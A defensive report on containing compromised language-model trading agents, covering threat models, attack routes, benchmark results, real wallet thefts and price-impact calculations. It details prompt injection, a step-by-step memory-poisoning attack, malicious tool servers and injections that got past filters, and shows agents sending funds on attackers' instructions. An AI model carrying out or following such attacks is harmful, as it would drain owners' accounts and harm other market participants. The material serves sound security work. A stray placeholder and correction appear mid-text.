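# Containing a compromised trading agent in a shared market: isolation, monitoring and hard stops

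## Trading agents and the market they share

A trading agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that reads market information and decides on or places orders. Computers have traded on exchanges for decades, but older trading programs work mainly from numbers such as prices, volumes and figures in company accounts. A language model can also read news articles, regulatory filings and social-media posts, and it can give reasons for a trade in ordinary sentences. Using these sources creates new risks, because anyone can write a post, including people who would profit from someone else's bad trade.

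Containment means limiting the damage when a trading agent goes wrong. That damage can reach the agents that receive its messages, as well as people and programs whose only connection to it is that they trade the same shares. Filtering the agent's messages protects the other agents in its system, but not a stranger who sells because the price has dropped. It therefore helps to trace a single order from the news to the market.

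### From a headline to an order

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source design that copies the departments of a trading firm. Suppose the owner of such a system holds shares in a drug company, and a headline reports that the company's main trial has failed.

Four analyst agents work at the same time. The news analyst reads the article alongside government announcements and other economic news. The sentiment analyst searches Reddit and X and scores the public mood. The fundamentals analyst estimates what the company is worth from its financial statements, earnings reports and insider transactions. The technical analyst looks for patterns in past prices and trading volumes. Each writes a short report with key figures and a recommendation, and stores it in a record that the other agents can query.

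Two researcher agents then debate for a set number of rounds. The "bullish" one argues for holding or buying the shares, and the "bearish" one argues against. A facilitator agent picks the prevailing view and records it. The trader agent reads all this and decides on a trade, including its size and timing, with written reasons. A risk-management team then discusses the plan from risk-seeking, neutral and cautious standpoints. It may adjust the plan, for example by adding a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a stated level. Finally, a fund manager agent reviews the discussion, approves the trade and executes it.

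Xiao and colleagues argue that long free-form conversations between agents lose and distort details, as in the children's game of telephone, and that structured documents like these written reports reduce the problem. The reports offer less protection against a statement that was false from the start. The news analyst can summarize a forged article as neatly as a real one. Other agents then debate that summary, a decision rests on the debate, and the fund manager reads a discussion of the decision. The risk managers and the fund manager are also language-model agents, so the final approval is another model's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

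In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined the released code of seven academic trading designs, including TradingAgents, and found no path for executing orders in any of them. Anyone who deploys one of these designs has to build the connection to a broker, along with any checks on the orders sent through it.

### Broker, exchange and order book

A broker is a firm that holds a customer's cash and shares and sends the customer's orders to market. An agent logs in to the broker with credentials, much as a person does with a password. The broker may send an order to an exchange, where buyers and sellers meet, or to a trading firm that fills it directly at prices close to those on the exchange.

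The exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), sorted by price. A participant who names a price places a limit order, which waits in the book until somebody accepts it. To trade at once, a participant sends a market order, which takes the best offers available. Market makers are firms that continually post both bids and asks and earn the difference. A market is more liquid when more shares are on offer near the current price.

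Suppose the order book for a small company's stock holds the bids below, and a trading agent sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. The figures are invented.

| Price bid | Shares wanted | Shares the agent sells | Shares still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| $19.95 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $19.80 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| $19.50 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The agent receives about $19.89 a share on average, and the best bid has dropped from $20.00 to $19.50, or 2.5%. Price impact is how far the price moves for each share bought or sold, here 50 cents over 1,000 shares, or a twentieth of a cent per share. An order for 100 shares would not have moved the best bid. The full order might not have moved it either in the stock of a very large company, with thousands of shares waiting at every price. An order's effect on the price therefore depends on its size relative to the book.

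Everyone who follows the share now sees the new price. The last trade, at $19.80, triggers another investor's stop-loss order, set at $19.85, which sells into the bids at $19.50. At a different firm, a technical analyst agent reports the sharp fall as a warning sign. Neither the investor nor the analyst agent received any message from the agent that sold first. Wang and Saxena describe markets as reflexive, meaning that prices shape the decisions that set the next prices. Harm can therefore spread between uncompromised agents simply because they all read the same price.

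The price often recovers as new buyers find $19.50 cheap and market makers refill the order book. But if sellers arrive faster than buyers, the fall can trigger more selling and become a flash crash, a steep fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known case, in May 2010, briefly erased nearly one trillion dollars in value.

Xiao and colleagues evaluated their design on historical data, as is common in this field. Such a test replays recorded prices, which the agent's own orders don't change. It can therefore show whether a strategy would have made money at those prices, but not how it would have affected other people.

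### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

In research on trading software, "multi-agent" usually refers to the pipeline inside one firm. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a paper on trading tools for agents, uses the word for systems that mirror investment firms, with debating roles and hierarchies of managers and analysts. Here, "multi-agent trading system" also means several trading agents that exchange messages inside one firm's pipeline. A single owner can read their messages, change their instructions and disconnect any of them.

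Agents in a shared market belong to different owners, may never exchange a message, and affect one another through orders and prices. No owner can inspect or switch off another owner's agent. A broker can block its own customers' agents and an exchange can pause trading, but neither sees the reasoning behind an order.

The same agent usually belongs to both settings, but its role determines how it can do harm. A compromised trader agent can place orders directly, while a compromised sentiment analyst without trading credentials has to mislead the trader agent first.

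### Compromised, faulty, or wrong together

A trading agent is compromised when an attacker has turned its inputs, instructions, tools, memory or credentials to their own ends. The attacker can choose which share to trade and when, and can keep each step small enough to escape attention. The attacker doesn't need to steal from the victim's account. Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker who takes a position beforehand profits when the manipulated trade moves the price.

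A faulty agent may work from an outdated price feed, misplace a decimal point or lose an important qualification somewhere between the analyst's report and the order. Its mistakes can be just as expensive as a compromised agent's, but no adversary is directing the agent or trying to avoid detection.

In the remaining case, no agent is broken. Many agents, each doing what its owner intended, make the same trade at the same time, which is known as herding. Each sale may be reasonable on its own, but the bids in the table above total 2,000 shares, so two agents selling 1,000 each would exhaust them. Shared designs make herding more likely. Wang and Saxena write that builders copy a few published designs that share models and news feeds, and they cite a measurement from a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

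The remedy depends on whether the trouble comes from one agent or many. Cutting off a single compromised or faulty agent removes the source, but when several hundred agents are all selling, cutting off one of them changes almost nothing. In that case, it helps to limit each agent or pause the whole market.

A false headline that many agents read falls between these cases. An attacker is behind it, and under the definition above every agent that acts on it is compromised through its inputs. But the damage resembles herding, because the agents all work as designed and a monitor that compares them with one another will find no outlier. It can also be hard to tell which kind of failure is under way while losses are mounting, so an operator may have to act before knowing the cause. Wang and Saxena note that the losses from a poisoned memory look like ordinary market noise.

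### Deployment by late 2026

The clearest public figures come from Robinhood, an American broker for private investors, which began letting customers connect their own AI agents to trading accounts in May 2026. At the launch, Robinhood (2026) said that agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate", which is a weaker commitment than having customers approve every trade. Two months later, Robinhood (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that nearly 100,000 customers had such accounts, which held just over $100 million in total. That is roughly $1,000 per customer and about 0.03% of the $369 billion on the platform.

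By 29 September the number of customers had passed 150,000, as Robinhood (2026) announced in *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket*. This is still only about one in 190 of the 28.7 million funded customers that Robinhood (2026), in its operating data for October, gave for the end of September. TradingPedia placeholder

(Correction: the bracketed placeholder at the end of the paragraph above is a slip of mine and should be deleted. The section continues here.)

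The agents made nearly 30 million tool queries a day, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). A tool query can be as simple as looking up a price, so this figure doesn't indicate how many orders the agents placed. The number of accounts opened also doesn't indicate how many are active.

Robinhood has since added its own agents to its app, which may matter more than these totals. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that users can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers will have different holdings and instructions, but a very large number could end up relying on the same two suppliers.

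Professional trading desks appear to be more cautious. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reported that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Regulators are considering safeguards before trading agents are widely adopted. According to the headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), the United Kingdom's central bank is exploring ways to switch off trading systems in an emergency.

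### Planning for agents that will be compromised

Part of Wang and Saxena's threat model assumes that an attacker already controls one or more agents and that other agents still trust what these produce. They ask whether a system can detect malicious coordination, isolate the compromised agents and contain the effects. They also urge operators to corroborate sources, keep interrupts that bypass the model and enforce loss limits outside it. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions is of little use once an attacker can change them.

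For someone who has to build or run such a system, the same assumption leads to five practical measures:

- Monitor each agent for abnormal behaviour, such as unfamiliar shares, unusual order sizes or a sudden change of pace. This suits a single deviating agent better than a crowd that errs together.
- Make it possible to isolate one agent without stopping the rest, which requires separate credentials and accounts. If all agents share one login, the operator can only stop everything or nothing.
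- Require approval when several agents want to make large trades in the same direction. Each order may be within its own limit while the total is far too large for the book. A firm can do this only for its own agents.
- Treat messages between agents as untrusted, even when they come from inside the same pipeline. A report from another agent is a claim to check, and it should never carry the authority of an instruction.
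- Give a person a hard stop, meaning the power to revoke an agent's trading authority at once. It has to work at the credentials or at the broker, because a compromised agent may ignore a request to stop.

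## How a trading agent becomes compromised

A threat model is a short document that lists what an attacker could gain from a system, which parts the attacker can reach, and which parts the defenders assume are safe. For a trading agent, the attacker's access deserves the most attention. Editing the agent's instructions usually requires a login, but anyone can post a rumour on social media that the agent might read, and restricting access to the instructions doesn't protect against such rumours.

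*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) represents everything a model reads before it acts as a context, *c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*), where *p* is the user's request, *d* is outside data such as news and prices, *k* is fixed background knowledge, and *h* is the stored history of earlier work. An attacker adds content to one of these parts that makes the model likely to take an action the user would not have allowed. For example, a forged article changes *d*, and a poisoned memory changes *h*. Stolen broker credentials fall outside the notation, because a thief can use them to trade without the model.

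The document also has to define a successful attack. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents, counts an attack as successful only if the planted content changed what the agent did and the agent carried out the attacker's goal. A trading desk can use the same rule to tell a compromised agent from a faulty one.

### False and manipulated sources

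Manipulating the news and social-media posts that an agent reads requires the least access. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can forge, delay or selectively alter them, but who cannot see or change the agent's prompts or model. Patlan and colleagues describe a version in which someone runs many fake accounts that all praise the same crypto token. An agent that trades on public mood then buys the token from the attacker at an inflated price.

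An attack that uses false news is hard to notice because the agent's reasoning may be sound even though its premise is false. Filters against prompt injection look for text that gives the agent commands, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions. A headline saying that a drug company's main trial has failed contains no command, and acting on such headlines is the agent's job. The only useful check is whether the trial really failed, which cannot be determined from the text alone. Delayed news is even harder to catch because every item the agent reads is genuine.

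### Injected instructions

For prompt injection, the attacker has to place text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a chat. The agent then treats the text as if its owner had written it. Wang and Saxena point out that in trading, a small change to a number is enough, and that it is harder to spot than an instruction to break the rules.

Wang and Saxena cite LivePI as evidence that these attacks still work on newer models. In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use email, chat, files and the web, on a real server with test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks on it with each of five models that were current in spring 2026. The attacks had five goals, including leaking private emails, switching off a firewall and sending cryptocurrency to a stranger. The table gives the attack success rate,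 the share of cases in each row that succeeded.

| Channel (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
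| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The overall range of attack success rates, 10.7% to 29.6%, depends heavily on the mix of channels. Fifteen of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 came through group chat. Excluding group chat, its rate falls to 3 in 154, or about 2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's is still about 23%. Attacks through group chat succeeded against every model partly because OpenClaw, the software around the model, gave group members' messages the same label as the owner's requests. In the notation above, the attacker's text arrived as *p* instead of *d*. A desk that lets people talk to its agents in a shared chat should check how its software labels their messages before it compares models.

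Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, and none of the goals they tested was a stock trade, so these figures don't predict what would happen at a trading desk. They also tested a defence that filters incoming text and checks each tool call against fixed rules. It stopped every attack on GPT-5.3-Codex and interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. But they wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and didn't test the defence on the other models.

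Attackers can also adapt to a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares a fixed set of injections with newly generated ones. With no defence, the fixed set succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time. A filter called PIGuard cut that rate to zero, but the agent's success at its ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The generated injections still got past the filter 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% on banking tasks.

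How much the owner's request leaves to the agent also matters, and "Manage my portfolio" leaves a great deal. *AutoDojo* reports that attacks on an older, undefended model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded 66.7% of the time on banking tasks that left the most to the agent, compared with 13.9% on fully specified ones.

In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet that a service called Bankr had provided for Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer functions, then used a coded message to get Grok to authorise a transfer. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) says that the message was in Morse code and puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000.

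CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes in its headline that the attacker did not need the wallet's private key, the secret code that normally controls it. Bankr's founder said publicly that Grok's account on X was the wallet's only control. So anyone who could get Grok to post the right message could move the money. Bankr says about 80% of the funds have come back.

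### Misused tools

An agent gets prices and places orders through tools, which are programs it can call. One way an attacker can misuse these tools is to get an instruction into the agent that makes it use a genuine tool for the wrong purpose. Wang and Saxena note that the damage then depends on the size of the account and the amount of borrowed money, not on the number of calls. A single order can do the damage, so a monitor that only counts calls may not detect anything unusual.

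The other way is to control the tool itself, which requires access to its supplier, its code or the connection to it. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) connected a trading agent to a fake server that supplied prices and social-media posts. The server used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. It worked normally until a set date, so a test before then would have found nothing wrong.

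On 22 October the server reported Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, both about 60% below their previous prices. The agent spent most of its cash on the two shares. A day later the server reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day its log still listed nine Apple shares that it had sold. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model failing to track its trades. However, the data supplied that day showed that the agent had kept part of its holdings, so false input may explain the error just as well.

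The false prices came with matching false posts, so comparing the two would have made the prices look correct to the agent. The evidence is a three-day log with no attack-free run for comparison. It shows that the attack can work, but not how often.

Attackers can compromise an agent through code packages in a similar way. LivePI included four cases with an attacker's repository, and four of the five models completed the attacker's goal in all of them. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the risk is relevant to trading desks because some published trading designs run model-written code without a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the code can reach.

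### Poisoned memory

Many agents save past conversations and trades, then reread them before the next decision. An attacker can change this record directly, which requires access to the database, or indirectly, by sending the agent a message that it will save.

Patlan and colleagues demonstrated both on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. Bots built with it managed over $25 million at the time. The researchers began with a plain request for money in a reply on X, and the agent sent them 0.001 ether on a test network, where the currency has no value. When they repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, the agent sent real money. Marking outside text as untrusted data stopped that attack. They then went through the memory:

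1. On Discord, a chat platform, the attacker sends a message that contains an invented exchange, laid out like the agent's own records, followed by a harmless question.
2. The agent answers only the harmless question, but saves the whole message.
3. Later, a different user asks the agent on X to transfer some cryptocurrency.
4. The agent retrieves the shared history, takes the invented exchange for its own past behaviour, and sends the money to the attacker's address.

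The transfer in this experiment also took place on a test network. The attack is difficult to trace because the Discord reply looked normal and the user on X made a legitimate request. The cause and the loss occurred on different platforms, with different people present.

Patlan and colleagues also built a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks and tried it on four models from 2024 and early 2025. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked against the strongest of them, while poisoned memory worked 55.1% of the time. These runs started with the false record already in memory, so the figure doesn't reflect the difficulty of planting it. Extra training cut a smaller model's failure rate on 121 attacks against simple tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%.

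Attackers can tamper with an agent's plans in the same way. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes attacks that write directly into the agent's stored list of planned steps.

### Stolen credentials

An attacker who steals the password or access key to the agent's broker account can send orders that look to the broker like the agent's own. Even if the login allows trading but not withdrawals, the attacker can profit by making the account buy shares that they want to sell. With a login to the agent's control panel, the attacker can influence trades less directly, by giving the agent instructions.

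The second kind of access seems to explain the best-known theft from a trading bot. AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether (roughly $100,000) on 18 March 2025. Its maintainer, who posts as 0rxbt, said a hacker had entered a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led the agent to send the money. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes him as saying that this was "not a result of agent manipulation", although the agent's account had posted that it "got baited".

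Later accounts also disagree. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), published the same day, gave the maintainer's account but also suggested that social-media posts had coaxed the agent. It noted that there was no detailed technical analysis yet. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) records unauthorised access to the dashboard followed by malicious prompts. PointGuard AI's *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* claims that the attackers tricked the agent without breaking into anything.

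The maintainer's version is the most credible because he could see the systems and gave specific details, although he had a reason to defend his agent. The agent's own account is unreliable because it generates its posts with a language model and, according to Protos, understated the loss as 30 ether. PointGuard AI sells monitoring for AI agents and gives no evidence for ruling out a break-in.

Even if an attacker queued the replies through the dashboard, the model still contributed to the theft, since the replies worked only because the agent could send money without another check. A cap on transfers would have limited the loss whichever explanation is right, while a stronger password could have helped only if somebody broke in.

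### What the attacks did to a portfolio

Cryptocurrency thefts usually end in a transfer to the attacker, but a compromised stock-trading agent is more likely to lose money through bad trades. Yan and colleagues measured some of these losses in TradeTrap. They divide a trading agent into four components: market intelligence, strategy formulation, portfolio and ledger handling, and trade execution. They tested attacks on the first three. They also name threats to trade execution, such as delayed orders, but report no tests of them.

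Yan and colleagues attacked one component at a time in two kinds of agent. "Adaptive" agents choose their own tools and steps, and "procedural" agents follow a fixed sequence. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100, an index of large technology and other companies, at recorded prices from October 2025. The test left out fees and the cost an agent incurs when its own trades move the price.

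| Attack | Agent | Return, clean | Return, attacked | Largest share of portfolio in one stock, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Adaptive | 11.59% | 5.26% | 80% → 77% |
| Fake news | Procedural | no matching run | 5.83% | no matching run → 19% |
| Rewritten instructions | Adaptive | 7.81% | 0.89% | 39% → 100% |
| Rewritten instructions | Procedural | 0.91% | 0.57% | 19% → 16% |
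| False trades in memory | Adaptive | 7.81% | 1.88% | 39% → 43% |
| False trades in memory | Procedural | 0.99% | −0.17% | 16% → 15% |
| False report of current holdings | Adaptive | 7.81% | 9.83% | 39% → 63% |
| False report of current holdings | Procedural | 0.91% | −61.02% | 19% → 100% |

The largest loss came from a single false number. The procedural agent kept receiving a report that it held a stock, and kept selling it. Because the test allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, the agent built up a large bet against the stock while the market was rising. By the end of the month, it had lost about $3,070 of its $5,000. Its cash balance grew throughout because every sale brought in money, so an operator who watched only the cash would have missed the loss.

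The adaptive agent received the opposite report, that it did not own a stock, and kept buying more. It earned more than in the clean run because the market rose, so an alarm based on losses would not have gone off while the agent put 63% of the portfolio into one stock. Comparing the agent's record with the broker's would have exposed both attacks.

Rewriting the adaptive agent's instructions changed its behaviour more visibly. The agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had almost all of its portfolio in one stock. Yan and colleagues call this prompt injection, but they edited the agent's main prompt directly, which requires far more access than planting text on a web page.

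The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the table compares single monthly results with no measure of random variation. The procedural agent's fall from 0.91% to 0.57%, for example, amounts to $17. Yan and colleagues also describe this agent as fairly resistant to fake news, but the 5.83% return can't support that without a clean run that included real news.

### A threat model for an example desk

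The following desk and its figures are invented. It holds $1 million in cash and about 40 American stocks at one broker, and places around 20 orders a day of about $20,000 each. Its instructions forbid borrowing and short selling, but the broker account allows both.

Four agents run the desk. The **news agent** reads articles, company filings and social media. The **data agent** fetches prices and company figures through an outside supplier's tool. The **trader agent** reads their reports, proposes trades and holds the broker login, which allows orders but not withdrawals. The **risk agent** compares each proposal with the desk's positions and approves or refuses it. All four read and write one shared memory, which stores the record of positions. One person, the operator, supervises them.

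An attacker most likely wants to take a position and then profit by making the desk push the price up or down. Attackers may also want to sell the desk worthless shares, learn its plans, or simply cause losses.

| Target | Access the attacker needs | What goes wrong | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agent | Ability to publish or post | Reports a false event, or follows an instruction hidden in a page | A false headline reads like any other news |
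| Data agent | Control of the supplier's tool or the connection to it | Passes on false prices or company figures | The format is correct and the tool worked in earlier tests |
| Trader agent | A misleading report from another agent, or access to its instructions | Sends harmful orders, with or without approval | The orders come from the usual login with written reasons |
| Risk agent | A false position record or a misleading proposal | Approves a trade that it should refuse | The desk has an approval on file |
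| Shared memory | Write access, or a message that an agent will save | All four agents work from a false history | The damage may appear days after the false entry |
| Broker login | A stolen key or password | The attacker trades without any agent | The broker sees a valid login |

The desk assumes that the broker's own records are correct, that the exchange works as intended, and that the operator is honest and can reach the broker by a separate route. It does not assume that any of its agents is safe, or that a message is true because another agent sent it.

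The system has three known gaps. The trader agent holds the login, so it can send an order without waiting for the risk agent's approval. No fixed rule outside the models limits orders, positions or daily losses. A false entry in the shared memory can mislead both the trader agent and the risk agent, so the risk agent's approval adds little protection against it.

**Risks without an attacker.** The desk lists faulty agents and herding separately, because the table above covers only attacks.

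## How one agent's orders disturb other participants

A compromised or faulty agent can harm other participants just by moving the price at which they trade. To estimate the harm, an analyst needs to know how far the agent can move the price, how long the move lasts, and who is likely to trade in the meantime.

### What one seller can do

Wang and Saxena built a simulated market whose price rule is simple enough to work through by hand. It has one share with a constant true value of $100, and time runs in steps of one second. In each step:

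*change in price = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise*

Here λ is the price impact, which starts at $0.0004 per share, and the noise is a random movement of about one cent. Value traders push the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it is below $100 and selling at the same rate when it is above.

If one agent sells 300 shares in a single order and we ignore noise, the price falls by 300 × $0.0004, or $0.12. In the next second the value traders buy 80 × 0.12 = 9.6 shares, which raises the price by slightly less than 0.4 cents and reverses 3.2% of the drop. Each later second reverses 3.2% of what remains. The time constant, meaning the time in which the drop shrinks to about 37% of its original size, is 1/0.032, or about 31 seconds. Someone who sells 100 shares immediately after the agent gets $12 less than they would have before the agent's order, but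 waiting two minutes reduces that loss to about 25 cents.

An agent that keeps selling has a more lasting effect. The price falls until the value traders buy as many shares each second as the agent sells. If the agent sells *r* shares a second, the price settles *r*/80 dollars below its true value. To cause a 5% fall, the agent must therefore sell about 400 shares a second. The price falls almost that far in two minutes, by which time the agent has sold 48,000 shares, worth $4.8 million at the starting price.

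The formula agrees well with the simulation. Wang and Saxena ran two large sell programs without any trading agents, one of 120,000 shares over ten minutes and one of 220,000 over five. The formula gives falls of 2.5% and 9.2%, and the simulation produced 2.6% and 9.2%.

An attacker who wants to move the price quickly needs fewer than 48,000 shares. A single sell order for 12,500 shares lowers the price by $5 immediately, because the value traders have no time to respond, but the price recovers half of that fall within about 22 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for deeper markets, where the value traders' demand is ten times higher and the price impact ten times lower, and for thinner markets, where the reverse is true.

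| Market | Fall after one 300-share sale | Single order that moves the price 5% | Steady selling that keeps it 5% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | $0.12 | 12,500 shares ($1.25 million) | 400 shares a second |
| Ten times deeper | $0.012 | 125,000 shares ($12.5 million) | 4,000 shares a second |
| Ten times thinner | $1.20 | 1,250 shares ($125,000) | 40 shares a second |

These calculations ignore thinning liquidity. In the full simulation, λ rises up to fivefold when the price becomes volatile, so the same 300-share sale can move the price by as much as 60 cents. The formula for steady selling is less sensitive to λ, because a higher λ also strengthens the effect of the value traders' purchases. When Wang and Saxena doubled λ, the larger sell program still lowered the price by 9.2%, but when they halved the value traders' demand, the fall doubled to 18.4%.

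The most important number is therefore how many buyers remain when the price drops, which is hard to know in advance. The order book shows only current bids, and their owners can cancel them. The simulated value traders never leave, so the formula probably understates the damage in a real panic.

Moving a price is also expensive. If each of the 48,000 shares sells at the going price, the seller receives about $180,000 less than the shares are worth. That cost discourages people from manipulating prices with their own money, but not an attacker who controls somebody else's agent, because the account's owner pays it.

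### Leverage, thin markets and followers

These figures can be used to test the claim that a single agent can disrupt a market. The average agent account at Robinhood held roughly $1,000 in mid-2026, enough to buy ten shares at $100 each. Selling them would lower the simulated price by 0.4 cents, less than the ordinary noise in one second.

The example desk, with $1 million in cash, is more dangerous. Its usual order of $20,000 moves the simulated price by about 8 cents. If an attacker made the trader agent spend all its cash on this stock in a single order, the price would jump by about $4 and then fall back within a minute or two. In a stock ten times deeper, the jump would be about 40 cents. In a stock ten times thinner, the desk could use about half its cash to keep the price 5% too high for a minute or more.

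A small agent needs leverage, a thin market or followers to do much harm to others. Large firms can do such harm without these because they can trade on a scale that no small account can match. In 2012, for example, faulty software at Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes.

**Leverage** means controlling a larger position than the account's own money would buy. At the example desk, only the instructions prevent borrowing, so an attacker who gets past them can place larger orders. Options, contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, can have a similar effect. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood announced in July 2026 that every American customer can let an agent trade options. Dealers who sell options usually trade the underlying shares to offset their risk. In some conditions this makes them buy as the price rises and sell as it falls, so an agent that only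 trades options can still affect people who only trade the stock.

The attacker can usually choose the stock, so a damage estimate should use the thinnest (least liquid) stock the account can trade. An estimate averaged over the stocks it normally holds will be too low.

**Followers** are other participants who trade in the same direction. They cost the attacker the least of the three because they trade with their own money. The 48,000 shares in the example equal the holdings of 160 agents with 300 shares each. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a few hundred agents reacting to one false headline are enough to cause a flash crash.

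There is much less evidence about one agent under an attacker's full control. Wang and Saxena found no study that measures how far such an agent moves a market where other language-model agents trade. Their simulation tests a false headline and large sell programs, so it doesn't measure this either.

### How followers arise

Wang and Saxena describe six channels through which one agent can affect others. The table indicates how common each channel is among the 15 academic trading designs they reviewed, seven of which have published code.

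| Channel | How others come to follow | In the published designs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared news | Many agents read the same report and act on it | 14 of 15 read news |
| Shared models | Agents built on one model draw the same conclusion | 12 of 15 papers used models from the GPT-4 family |
| Messages | One agent passes a claim to others, which rely on it | 10 of 15 pass free text between agents |
| Prices | A sale lowers the price that everyone else reads | 15 of 15 read past prices |
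| Shared memory and tools | Several agents use one stored record or one data supplier | 4 of 7 code releases save memory without checking it |
| People who copy output | Someone repeats an agent's reasoning where others will read it | 15 of 15 write reasons for their trades |

Messages and shared memory mostly connect agents inside one firm, so the firm can restrict both channels. Messages can also carry text that makes each receiving agent pass the attack on. The other channels, such as prices, connect different firms, and no single firm can close them. A desk can disconnect its compromised agent within seconds, but everyone can still see the price set by the agent's last order.

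Many agents may share the same news sources and models. Wang and Saxena observe from social media, without giving a count, that amateur builders tend to rely on the same few free data feeds. An attacker who offered a good free feed could steer many of their agents without knowing how any of them work. The figure for shared models comes from the papers and is already dated. Four of the seven code releases now include settings for newer models, and TradingAgents uses GPT-6 Sol by default. If many builders keep the default, they will still share a model.

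When people copy an agent's output, its source becomes harder to trace. For example, if a compromised agent writes a convincing reason to sell and its owner posts it on a forum, the post looks like a second opinion to other agents that read it.

Prices affect trading agents differently from news. To measure the difference, Wang and Saxena gave three language models 108 market descriptions, three times each. In each description, the model held 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced headline saying that the American securities regulator was investigating the company. With the headline, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. They nearly always sold all 300 shares.

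Without the headline, the models behaved less alike. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, and sometimes sold if it was losing money.

The 12-cent dip from one 300-share sale is far too small to set off sales like DeepSeek's. In these tests, a headline alone could start a wave of selling, while a falling price mainly added sellers when the fall was already steep. Stop-loss orders that many agents place at similar levels are another risk. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, lists simultaneous stop-losses as a plausible way for similar agents to increase volatility, not as a measured effect.

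### The crashes of 2010 and 2013

Two real crashes illustrate the difference between a large order and a false report. In the first, on 6 May 2010, a large sell program reached a market full of high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades in fractions of a second. These firms kept reselling their purchases to one another. Offers to trade became scarcer as volatility rose, and prices fell. Wang and Saxena, citing the joint report by staff of the two American market regulators, put the fall at about 9% and say prices recovered within the hour.

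The loss of nearly a trillion dollars is calculated with every share at its lowest price. Investors who held on through the recovery lost little. Those who sold near the bottom, perhaps through automatic stop-loss orders, took the losses.

Wang and Saxena argue that participants in the 2010 crash acted correctly on what they could see and still amplified a shock that none of them caused alone. The crash began with a very large seller, although it is sometimes used as a warning about small agents. In Wang and Saxena's thinly traded market, the program that imitates this seller sells as many shares as 733 agents with 300 shares each.

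An incident in April 2013 is closer to the danger from language-model agents. Someone hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report. Automated systems traded on it before anyone had checked it, and $136 billion of market value disappeared within minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. An attacker can move the market with a false report like this without placing an order.

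Wang and Saxena gave the same tweet to the three language models, with "the President" in place of Barack Obama's name. DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96%. Luna almost always held its shares, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. When the tweet contained Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini seems to have remembered the incident, which would not help it with a new hoax. A desk that tests its agents should therefore invent its own false headlines.

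Luna's caution also had limits. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release. The release dated from 2000 and was about Emulex, a technology company, but the models saw it with another company's name. The original had reached investors through a commercial news wire, so it looked like an ordinary company announcement.

### Evidence on herding among language models

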